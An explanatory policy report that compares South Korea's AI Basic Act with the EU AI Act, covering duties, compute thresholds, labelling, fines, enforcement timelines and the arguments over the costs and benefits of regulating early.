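| | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None | Ten |
| AI in sensitive fields | "High-impact": ten listed fields, if the effect may be significant | "High-risk": eight listed areas, plus safety parts of regulated products |
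| Check before launch | The company decides whether its AI is high-impact | The company checks that its AI meets the law's requirements; outside bodies check some biometric systems and products |
| Organisations that use AI on people | Often no duties, on MSIT's reading | Duties of their own |
| Very large models | At least 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can add others |
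| Labels | Visible or machine-readable; visible for deepfakes | Machine-readable marks, plus disclosure of deepfakes |
| Rights assessment | A duty to make efforts | Binding on public bodies and some private ones |
| Support for industry | A whole chapter | Test environments and lighter rules for smaller firms |
| Regulator | MSIT | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |

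The EU divides most duties between "providers", who develop AI and supply it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work. Cooley notes that the Korean roles don't match these, since a provider or a deployer could be either kind of Korean operator. The mismatch matters most for employers and hospitals that use AI on applicants or patients. They are clearly deployers in the EU, but MSIT tends to treat them as users with no duties.

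The European definitions also avoid the question of whether a bank that scores loans with its own AI "provides" it to anyone. The EU's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so such a bank in the EU would be both provider and deployer.

### Practices that only the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU law bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting crime based only on someone's profile, and mass-collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Companies may not use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation.

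The EU AI Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The cameras in the earlier example, which estimate whether pupils are bored, would therefore be illegal in EU schools, while in Korea they would at most be high-impact AI.

The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition applies only to law enforcement, and police can still use it to search for missing people, terrorists or suspects in serious crimes if a court or an independent authority approves. Many summaries make the ban sound broader. *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law as industry braces for compliance* (Kim), for example, describes it as a ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces.

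The two newest bans cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. They apply to apps built for this purpose, and to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. That would address failures like Grok's in January 2026.

### High-risk and high-impact AI

The Korean and EU lists overlap considerably. Both cover hiring, lending, energy, water, medical devices, schools and some police use of biometrics. The EU list also includes university exams, border control, asylum and the courts. It covers software that decides on promotions and dismissals or assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour, so Jeon Jong-deok's bill on workers would bring the Korean list closer to the EU's.

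The laws differ more in how they treat doubtful cases. In the EU, a listed use is high-risk unless the provider can show that it poses no significant risk, for example because the AI only does a narrow clerical task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. The Korean Act has no such presumption for its listed fields.

Whether a human makes the decision also matters less under the EU law. Jie describes Korean high-impact AI as fully automated, whereas the EU duty to inform people applies even if the AI only assists with a decision. Both laws regulate AI by its use and apply technical thresholds, so Jie is less reliable in assigning the first approach to the EU and the second to Korea.

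### Who checks the AI before it goes on sale

In the EU, as in South Korea, nobody outside the company inspects the AI for most listed uses, although European checks before sale are often contrasted with Korean self-review. Providers of hiring, lending and education software check their own systems. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems, chiefly if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards, and for products that already need an independent check, such as many medical devices.

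But the European self-check is much more demanding. A provider must verify that the system meets binding requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration, keeps it for ten years, adds the CE mark found on other regulated products and registers the system in an EU database.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that decides its AI is not high-risk, even though it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, must still register it. A Korean company in the same position only keeps an internal record. The European rule makes it easier for regulators to spot companies that wrongly claim this exception, because they can see which ones have claimed it.

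### What follows from 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The EU's threshold for very large models is a tenth of Korea's, but how each law uses its threshold matters as much. Korea's law imposes no safety duties for models below its threshold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to show that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, and it must publish a list of all models classed as posing a systemic risk.

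Under the EU act, providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Korean developers above the threshold would have broadly similar duties. The European Commission has stronger powers than MSIT to check the results, because it can demand access to a model, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. EU fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

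The EU also has rules for smaller general-purpose models, while the AI Basic Act does not. Providers of these models need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Commission guidelines treat 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and Upstage's Solar Open used about 14 times that many. If Upstage offers the model in the EU, it probably has duties there that it doesn't have in South Korea. An open-source licence would exempt it from the documentation requirement, but it would still need the copyright policy and the summary.

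### Labels for different people

In the EU, the provider of a generative AI system has to mark the system's output in a form that software can detect. The Seoul start-up with the image app would be such a provider because it offers the app under its own name. It could rely on a watermark from the American model company, but it would have to make sure the watermark was there.

The EU Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, and many people it counts as deployers have no such duty in Korea. A film studio or professional YouTuber who publishes a realistic AI-generated scene is a deployer under the EU Act but only a user under the Korean Act. Both laws allow a less obtrusive notice for artistic works. The EU also requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither law applies to private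 individuals who post a fake for personal reasons.

Kim Woo-young's bill on minor edits closely follows the European wording, including the "or" that leaves a loophole for edits that add a false background. But the European exemption removes only the provider's duty to mark the file. A professional who publishes a fake picture of someone at a protest they never attended must still disclose that it is a deepfake. The Korean bill would be safer if it also left the stricter rule for deepfakes unchanged.

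### Rights assessments, support and regulators

The EU Act will require public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. Other private companies will not have to do this. Article 35 of the Korean Act covers more organisations because it applies to all operators of high-impact AI, but they only have to make an effort to carry out an assessment.

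South Korea's law combines AI regulation with industrial policy, while the EU law contains little industrial policy. The EU law does require each member state to have a supervised test environment for new AI by August 2027, and it lets smaller companies use simpler paperwork. Europe funds chips, research and start-ups through other programmes.

The EU divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office in Brussels. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It is simpler for companies in Korea, which have only one ministry to ask, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). But MSIT also wants the companies it regulates to grow.

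### Which duties bind in December 2026?

| | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None | Eight since February 2025, two more since 2 December 2026 |
| High-impact or high-risk AI | In force since January 2026 | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products |
| Telling people about AI and labelling its output | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2026; older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to add marks |
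| Very large models | In force since January 2026, but MSIT has named no covered model | In force since August 2025; models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| Rights assessment | Only an effort, since January 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Fines | Possible by law, but MSIT generally holds them back | Possible for bans and transparency, and since August 2026 for general-purpose models |

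On paper, South Korea is therefore stricter than the EU for now on AI in hiring, lending and health care. But MSIT is holding back investigations, so the stricter rules have little effect on companies that would rather wait to comply.

### One hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a software company in Seoul earned 1 trillion won last year. It sells private employers in Seoul and Berlin the hiring tool from the earlier example, which scores CVs and recorded interviews.

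In Seoul, the company should treat the tool as high-impact because some recruiters will rely on its scores. The company already has to give advance notice and meet all the duties in Article 34. The employer may have no duties.

In Berlin, the duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet, but the ban on emotion recognition does. If the tool infers from an applicant's face or voice that they are nervous or enthusiastic, the company probably has to remove that feature, because the Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace. The feature is legal in Seoul. If a chatbot conducts the interviews, the company must also design it so that applicants know they are talking to AI.

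From December 2027, the company would have to check the tool against all the European requirements, register it and appoint a representative in the EU, whatever its revenue. The employer in Berlin would have duties too:

- give a trained person the authority to oversee the tool
- watch for problems, and stop using the tool if it presents a serious risk
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months
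- tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI, and tell staff and their representatives if the tool will also be used on them.

The private employer would not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but a rejected applicant could ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The EU has postponed the article that makes hiring tools high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so applicants probably can't use this right before December 2027.

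The company could avoid most of this for a while. The high-risk duties won't apply to a tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For tools meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. The postponement therefore gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, even though the software may need correcting.

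### What the company could pay

EU fines for large companies are a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At about 1,750 won to the euro, the share of turnover is higher for the first three violations in the table.

| Violation | Maximum in South Korea | Maximum in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An AI interviewer doesn't disclose that it is AI | 30 million won | 30 billion won |
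| The company neglects risk management | 30 million won, only if it disobeys an order | 30 billion won, from December 2027 |
| The tool infers applicants' emotions from their faces | None, as the Act doesn't ban it | 70 billion won |
| The company misleads the regulator | None for this alone | About 13 billion won |

The maximum European fine for the same missing notice is a thousand times the Korean one. If the company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office could also impose a daily penalty until the company complied. The guide to the Omnibus puts this penalty at up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, which here is about 137 million won a day, more than four times the largest Korean fine.

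The gap nearly disappears for small companies, because the EU applies the *lower* of the two figures to them. A start-up with revenue of 1 billion won would face a maximum of 30 million won for most violations under either law. For a start-up with less revenue, the Korean maximum would be higher.

### Was it the first comprehensive AI law?

Kim calls South Korea the first country to *enforce* a comprehensive AI law and the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to *enact* one. The dates support the enactment claim better than the enforcement claim.

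| Law | Passed or signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | August 2024, with duties from February 2025 to August 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 28 May 2025 | Mostly 4 June 2025, fully 1 September 2025 |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | September 2025 | 10 October 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
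| Kazakhstan, Law on Artificial Intelligence | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 |

**Japan** passed its law five months after South Korea but brought it into force much sooner. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies. The law resembles the half of the Korean Act that promotes AI.

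Italy has a stronger claim to being first. Its law requires employers to tell workers, and professionals to tell clients, when they use AI, and it requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. It also makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But Italy wrote the law to complement the EU AI Act, which contains most of the duties for companies that develop AI.

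Kazakhstan's AI law took effect four days before South Korea's, making it the clearest counterexample to the claim that South Korea was the first to enforce a law of this kind. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some manipulative uses and social scoring, and requires labels on AI-generated content.

"Enforce" is also an odd word for the law taking effect on 22 January, since MSIT had just promised not to investigate or fine most companies for at least a year.

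South Korea appears to have been the first individual country to *pass* a broad AI law with binding duties for private companies. Peru passed an AI law in 2023, but it was short and mainly about promoting AI. South Korea also seems to have been the first place to have duties on sensitive uses, AI-generated content and very large models all in force at the same time. Kazakhstan's law doesn't appear to have separate duties for very large models, and the EU won't have all three in force until December 2027. The EU had originally planned this for August 2026, and the delay extended South Korea's lead from about six months to more than 22.

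### Was it first on frontier safety?

Jie reported that Korean officials called the safety duties for very large models a world first in legislation. But Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, told reporters that the law was "not about boasting that we are the first in the world".

The officials' claim is wrong. The EU passed its duties for systemic-risk models six months before the Korean vote, and those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than five months before Korea's. California's SB 53 also took effect earlier, three weeks before the AI Basic Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", according to Schwab and colleagues. Large developers must publish a safety framework and generally report such incidents within 15 days.

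South Korea was therefore second to pass such duties and third to bring them into force. It was the first country to do either only if we exclude both the EU and its 27 member states, where the European duties already applied. The European duties also covered some companies from the start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by August 2025, whereas the Korean duties, in MSIT's view, covered no model when they took effect.

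## Does South Korea gain or lose by regulating early?

South Korea's duties for AI companies took effect before most countries had any. The government hoped the rules would make people more willing to use AI, while critics feared they would hold companies back. So far there is little evidence of a large effect in either direction.

The table sets out the main arguments as causal claims, with the evidence that would support each.

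| Claimed effect of regulating early | How it would work | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Gain: more investment | Companies can predict the rules, so they risk more money | Investors who cite the rules as a reason |
| Gain: faster adoption | People who feel protected use AI more | Trust and use growing faster after January 2026 |
| Gain: influence abroad | Other governments copy an early model | Foreign laws with distinctly Korean features |
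| Gain: readiness for Europe | Work done for the Korean rules also meets European ones | Overlap between the two sets of duties |
| Loss: slower start-ups | Founders drop or move products because they fear vague rules | Products withheld, or launched abroad first |
| Loss: an advantage for foreign rivals | MSIT can punish Korean companies more easily | Korean companies penalised while foreign ones go free |
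| Loss: outdated definitions | Lawmakers write them before they know the technology | Amendments that repair definitions |
| Loss: friction with the United States | American companies complain to Washington about the duties | American demands or tariffs aimed at the Act |

Several familiar objections to the Act have nothing to do with timing. For example, labels would be just as easy to remove under a law passed in 2030.

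### The government and two think tanks

Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy at MSIT, made the government's case two days before the Act took effect. According to Jie, Kim said the goal was for people to use AI "with a sense of trust". Kim didn't claim the law was perfect, but said the Assembly had passed it "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

ITIF prefers the Act's industrial policy to its regulation. Instead of using a computing threshold, it would have the AI Safety Institute test AI systems already in use, and it would judge companies by how their systems perform rather than by their paperwork.

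ITIF usually sides with the technology industry, and its funders include large technology companies. For example, its paper *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) accuses Korea's competition authority of bias. By the paper's calculation, the average financial penalty for an American company from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the average for a Korean one. Without cases about abuse of a dominant position, the ratio falls to three. Neither ratio alone shows bias, since the American companies may have been larger or done more harm.

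In a Stimson Center assessment, the cyber risk analyst Seungmin Helen Lee argues that the Act's definitions are unclear, its duties weigh too heavily on small companies, and its fines are too low to matter to larger ones. Lee recommends that MSIT work with other ministries to define high-impact AI and align the new rules with existing laws. Lee then favors phased enforcement with higher penalties over a longer grace period. The phases would be modeled on the EU's timetable, which the EU pushed back less than three weeks after the paper appeared.

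### Does the law attract investment?

Ha Jung-woo, the strategy council's vice-chair, wants the Act to make AI rules predictable for companies. This can attract investment only if the rules are clear and investors care about predictability.

The rules are not yet very clear. In September 2026, 조 found companies still confused about labels and high-impact AI, although MSIT had issued detailed guidelines by then. The law professor Seon Ji-won objects to leaving important criteria in guidelines because it makes the law less certain. The government is also preparing to amend the Act, so a company planning a data centre or a new product today can't be sure what its duties will be in 2028.

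The Act may also matter little to investors. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced the following month that it would invest another $5 billion in South Korea by 2031. Both knew the Act was coming, so it evidently didn't deter them. But the decree and guidelines were still drafts, so legal certainty can hardly have attracted them.

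The International Trade Administration tells American exporters that South Korea remains attractive because the government combines regulation with industrial support and a transition period. On this account, the country's appeal comes more from the subsidies and delayed enforcement than from the law's duties.

AWS has since argued that regulations that differ from country to country discourage investment, and that governments should build on international standards (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). If AWS is right, an early national law helps investors only if other countries later adopt similar rules. Otherwise, global companies have one more set of rules to follow.

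### Do people trust AI more because of it?

Koreans have had reasons to distrust AI. The Stimson Center's paper cites the chatbot iLuda, which its developer withdrew in 2021, within weeks of its release, after it used abusive language, and the sexual deepfakes that users spread on Telegram in 2024. During the 2025 presidential election, people shared AI-generated pictures of Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong.

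This distrust didn't stop people from using AI. Microsoft estimated that the share of working-age people in South Korea who used generative AI rose from about 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to about 31 percent in the second. That was one of the fastest increases in the world, and it came before any of the Act's duties applied. Microsoft's explanations included government policy, improvements in the leading models' Korean, and a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits.

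To show that the law speeds up adoption, researchers would need to find extra growth after January 2026 and some sign that it came from trust. Nobody appears to have published results from asking Koreans the same survey questions about trust before and after the Act took effect.

There are also reasons to expect a small effect. People would probably feel most reassured by safeguards for AI in hospitals, banks and hiring, but when the Act took effect the government said that no domestic service counted as high-impact. Most people therefore see the law's effects only in a notice on a chatbot or a logo on a picture.

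ITIF argues that labels could mislead people. People used to seeing labels on AI-generated pictures may assume that a picture without one is real, although it may be AI-generated and come from a foreign website that ignores Korean rules. The law would then increase trust in unlabeled AI-generated pictures. In a survey that only measured trust in AI, this would look like a success. It would be more useful to test whether people can tell reliable AI products from unreliable ones and genuine pictures from fakes.

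### Have other countries copied it?

South Korea is a weak candidate for a model for other countries because it took much of its design from the EU. Even the term "high-impact" had appeared earlier, in a 2022 Canadian bill. Kim Kyeong-man said MSIT was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", which suggests the ministry saw itself as joining an existing trend.

Countries that legislated later have taken different approaches. Japan's law has no penalties for companies. Vietnam passed a broad AI law in December 2025 that, like the Korean Act, combines risk-based duties with support for industry. The resemblance is weak evidence that Vietnam copied South Korea, because a government can decide independently that it wants both safety and growth. A foreign law that copied a more unusual feature, such as asking a ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact, would be better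 evidence, but no such case seems to be known.

The clearest praise from abroad is for MSIT's handling of the first year. According to 심, AWS called South Korea a reference case for global regulation because the government had put guidance ahead of punishment. The Act may affect AWS, so its approval of a year without fines is not surprising. Another government could also copy the lenient first year without copying any of the Act's articles.

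The law professor Park warns other countries against South Korea's confusion of roles, but a later law could have made the same mistake.

At present, European law seems to be influencing South Korean law rather than the reverse. Both Ahn Cheol-soo's labelling bill and the government's plan to give separate duties to organisations that use AI would bring the Korean law closer to the European one.

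### Does it prepare companies for Europe?

This is the most plausible of the four gains, though it applies only to some companies.

For the start-up with the image app, the gain depends on how it labels its cartoons. A machine-readable label would already do much of what the EU requires, but if the start-up chooses a logo, it will have to add a second label before it can offer the app in Europe.

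The hiring software company could gain more, because it can practise risk management, human oversight and record-keeping in Seoul for almost two years before the European duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027. It would still have to check its tool against the more detailed European requirements, but it would already have the staff and many of the documents. However, it gets this practice only if it treats the tool as high-impact, and it could use the government's statements in January 2026 as an excuse not to.

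The Act gives developers of mid-sized models such as Solar Open no practice. The AI Safety Institute's guide to the European code of practice is more useful to them.

Mutual recognition would help Korean exporters more. In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA asked MSIT to accept notices that comply with an equivalent foreign law, which would mostly help American and European companies in Korea. Korean exporters would need the EU to accept Korean documents in return, and no such agreement appears to exist.

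### Are start-ups slowing down or leaving?

Ynetnews reported that Startup Alliance fears vague wording in the Act will push companies towards safe but less innovative products. This may well be happening, but it is hard to observe because a founder who drops a risky feature at the planning stage has no reason to announce it.

Withheld products are easier to count, at least for large companies. In 2024 Apple delayed some AI features in the EU and Meta held back a model there. Both blamed European regulation, though mainly competition and privacy rules. No company appears to have blamed the AI Basic Act for withholding a product from South Korea. This is fairly good evidence that the Act has not kept major products out of the country, since companies that dislike a regulation usually say so when they withhold something.

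Moving abroad wouldn't help a start-up much, because the Act covers foreign companies that serve Korean users. The start-up would avoid the Act only by giving up its Korean customers. It could more realistically launch in Japan first and wait for clearer rules in Korea.

Launching abroad first to delay complying with the Act makes more sense for some products than for others. An image app would avoid only a notice and some logos, which is a poor reason to launch in a foreign language. A company with a hiring tool could put off much more work. Researchers could check whether this is happening by comparing where Korean start-ups launched such products before and after 2026, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

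### Do foreign companies escape the duties?

On paper, foreign companies have no advantage over Korean ones, since the same duties apply to both. MSIT would find it harder to collect a fine abroad, but it doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet, so no Korean company seems to have paid a fine for something a foreign rival did without penalty.

American companies make the opposite complaint. CCIA says the computing threshold would mostly catch American developers and spare their Korean and Chinese competitors, which could break South Korea's trade commitments. It says the threshold would spare DeepSeek-V3, for example, a Chinese model it considers comparable to models the Act would cover.

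CCIA is right about that model's size. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The standard formula for training compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 percent of the threshold.

That doesn't make the threshold discriminatory. It depends on how much computing a developer used, so a Chinese or Korean model trained with 10^26 operations would be over it too. California, where many of the affected companies are based, uses the same number. CCIA's example is better evidence for its other argument, that a computing threshold misses capable models that were trained efficiently. CCIA also concedes that the safety requirements are "not onerous", so even if only one company had to meet them, it would not be at much of a disadvantage.

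### Are the definitions already out of date?

ITIF predicted in 2025 that the act's broad definition of an AI system would force "endless amendments". Lawmakers filed nine bills within six weeks in the summer of 2026, but none of those that 안 describes would narrow that definition. Most would add duties, clarify who they apply to, or remove them in some cases. An Assembly official told 안 that such bills keep coming because the law is new and people find gaps as they apply it.

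The Act's omissions are better evidence that it is becoming outdated. According to ZDNet Korea, the group drafting the revision has had to take up AI agents and physical AI as new subjects less than two years after the Assembly passed the Act.

Waiting would have helped somewhat. The delay after the 2023 bill failed let the Assembly add rules on generative AI. But by the time the Act took effect, AI agents had become the next gap in the rules. If lawmakers had waited to cover agents too, they would probably have missed whatever comes after them, and there would still be no duty to label deepfakes.

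How easily the government can fix a rule therefore matters more. It can change the computing threshold by decree, but only the National Assembly can rewrite the definition of generative AI. An early law is easier to keep up to date if it leaves technical details to the decree. But that gives companies less certainty, and certainty is one of the supposed gains of regulating early.

### Has it caused trouble with the United States?

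American industry groups complained about the Act in 2025. On 18 August, a week before President Lee met President Trump, six trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wrote to the US commerce secretary about digital trade barriers in Korea. They listed "an EU-inspired AI Act" among five problems and asked for South Korea to delay the Act or its enforcement. In October, CCIA named the Act's draft decree as one of several measures that "unduly target" American companies.

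In its comments on the draft, CCIA asked MSIT to suspend enforcement for at least six months and preferably a year. In November, MSIT settled on at least a year. American pressure may have contributed, but Korean companies also wanted a delay, and a Korean lawmaker had proposed a longer one in April, so domestic pressure was enough to explain the decision.

Since then, American complaints seem to have moved on to other subjects. In November 2025 the two governments promised that laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet *Korea Strategic Trade and Investment Deal* gives network fees and platform regulation as examples.

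The Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers followed in March 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, the Trade Representative criticises rules on cloud security, encryption and map data, and objects in a new section on AI infrastructure that in May 2025 MSIT accepted bids for GPUs and cloud services only from Korean companies. That objection is about the government's support for its own AI industry, so promoting AI may cause more friction than regulating it.

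The wider dispute over digital rules has grown. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress he hoped to see "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on these rules, according to The Korea Times (2026). In July the Korean trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, went to Washington and assured Google, Apple, AWS and others that Korean digital laws do not single out any country or company, according to *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (박, 2026).

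By November the Trade Representative was reportedly considering an investigation of Korean digital rules under Section 301, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. 정 (2026), in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까*, also reported that 18 Republican members of Congress had said these rules could cost the American economy up to $525 billion over ten years. That figure covers Korean digital regulation in general and does not isolate the AI Basic Act's share.

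American business groups sent the Trade Representative a letter the same month about three Korean bills they considered discriminatory. The bills concern online platforms, telecommunications and delivery app fees. The AI Basic Act was not among them, but this is only limited evidence that the groups don't object to it, because the letter was about bills and the Act is already law.

The tariffs Washington has actually proposed are a separate matter. They could reach 15 percent, or 25 percent if talks fail or Korea breaks its commitments. They rest on the claim that Korean industrial policy leads factories to produce too much, which South Korea rejects (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*).

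The Act has added little to the friction so far, probably because MSIT is hardly enforcing it. The complaints could return if South Korea strengthened the Act. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more American models, and fines linked to revenue would cost American companies the most.

### The view that the law changes little

A third position is that the Act is too light to bring large gains or losses. Min, a privacy lawyer, argues this most bluntly in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that takes no position itself. Min wrote it after MSIT presented the first draft of the decree in September 2025 and before the Act took effect.

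Min calls the law "largely an empty shell" and argues that the government neutralised it by postponing its consequences and limiting its reach. Official documents described the aim of the postponement as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". To limit the law's reach, MSIT chose not to add fields to the high-impact list and set the computing threshold at ten times the European one. It also let many companies that use AI rely on what the developer had already done, and required only larger foreign companies to have a representative.

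Some of this is overstated. Min expected a grace period of several years, while MSIT has promised at least one year. Service operators also have some duties of their own. Like the Stimson Center, Min mistakes the computing threshold for a speed.

But most of what has happened since supports the main point. The government's view is that the heaviest duties applied to nobody in January. There seem to have been no fines since. The main exception is transparency. Companies' questions to the help desk show that they have had to work out notices and labels, which is a small but real change.

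If Min is right, neither side should attribute much to the Act. An official couldn't credit it with a new data centre, and a start-up that failed in 2026 couldn't easily blame it. South Korea could also still choose between early and late regulation, because in practice it would begin to regulate only when MSIT starts to enforce the duties.

A law that changes little can still be unfair. A careful company reads the guidelines, pays a lawyer and writes a risk plan, while a competitor that does none of this saves the money as long as MSIT doesn't investigate. People affected by the AI are protected only if they happen to deal with the careful company. On this view, a long grace period does more harm the longer it lasts, which is a good argument for the Stimson Center's phased enforcement.

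Min expects privacy law to restrain AI companies more than the AI Basic Act will. The size of the fines supports this. The privacy regulator fined iLuda's developer about 103 million won in 2021 for misusing personal data, more than three times the AI Basic Act's maximum fine. In 2025 it fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data leak, roughly 4,500 times that maximum. But privacy law applies only where someone handles personal data, so it doesn't address a fake picture of a flood or a model that helps someone attack a power station.

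### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Even good figures for 2026 would not settle the argument, because too much else changed at the same time. The government proposed to triple its AI budget for the year. The Stimson Center's paper also lists a new technology fund of 763 billion won and a research plan worth 8.6 trillion won for strategic technologies, not all of it for AI. Investment in AI was also booming around the world.

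Suppose that private AI investment rose by 40 percent in South Korea in 2026 and by 30 percent in Japan. Comparing the two would remove the growth they share, but the remaining ten percentage points could still come from the Act, state money, or demand for Korean memory chips. The gap would also be ten points if the Act had lowered growth by five points while subsidies raised it by fifteen.

A comparison within South Korea would be better. Researchers could follow start-ups that sell hiring software and others that make games, since both face similar interest rates and can apply for much of the same support. If the hiring-software companies raised less money after January 2026, the Act might be the reason. But MSIT has not published which products are high-impact, so it is hard to sort companies into the two groups. Founders and investors may also have reacted when the Assembly passed the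 Act in 2024, so figures from 2025 may not show what would have happened without it.

Researchers could learn more once real enforcement starts, because companies' risks would change on a known date, while budgets change more gradually. They could learn most if MSIT enforced the duties one at a time. For example, if it enforced the notice duties first and the high-impact duties later, researchers could compare chatbot companies, which would be affected first, with hiring software companies.
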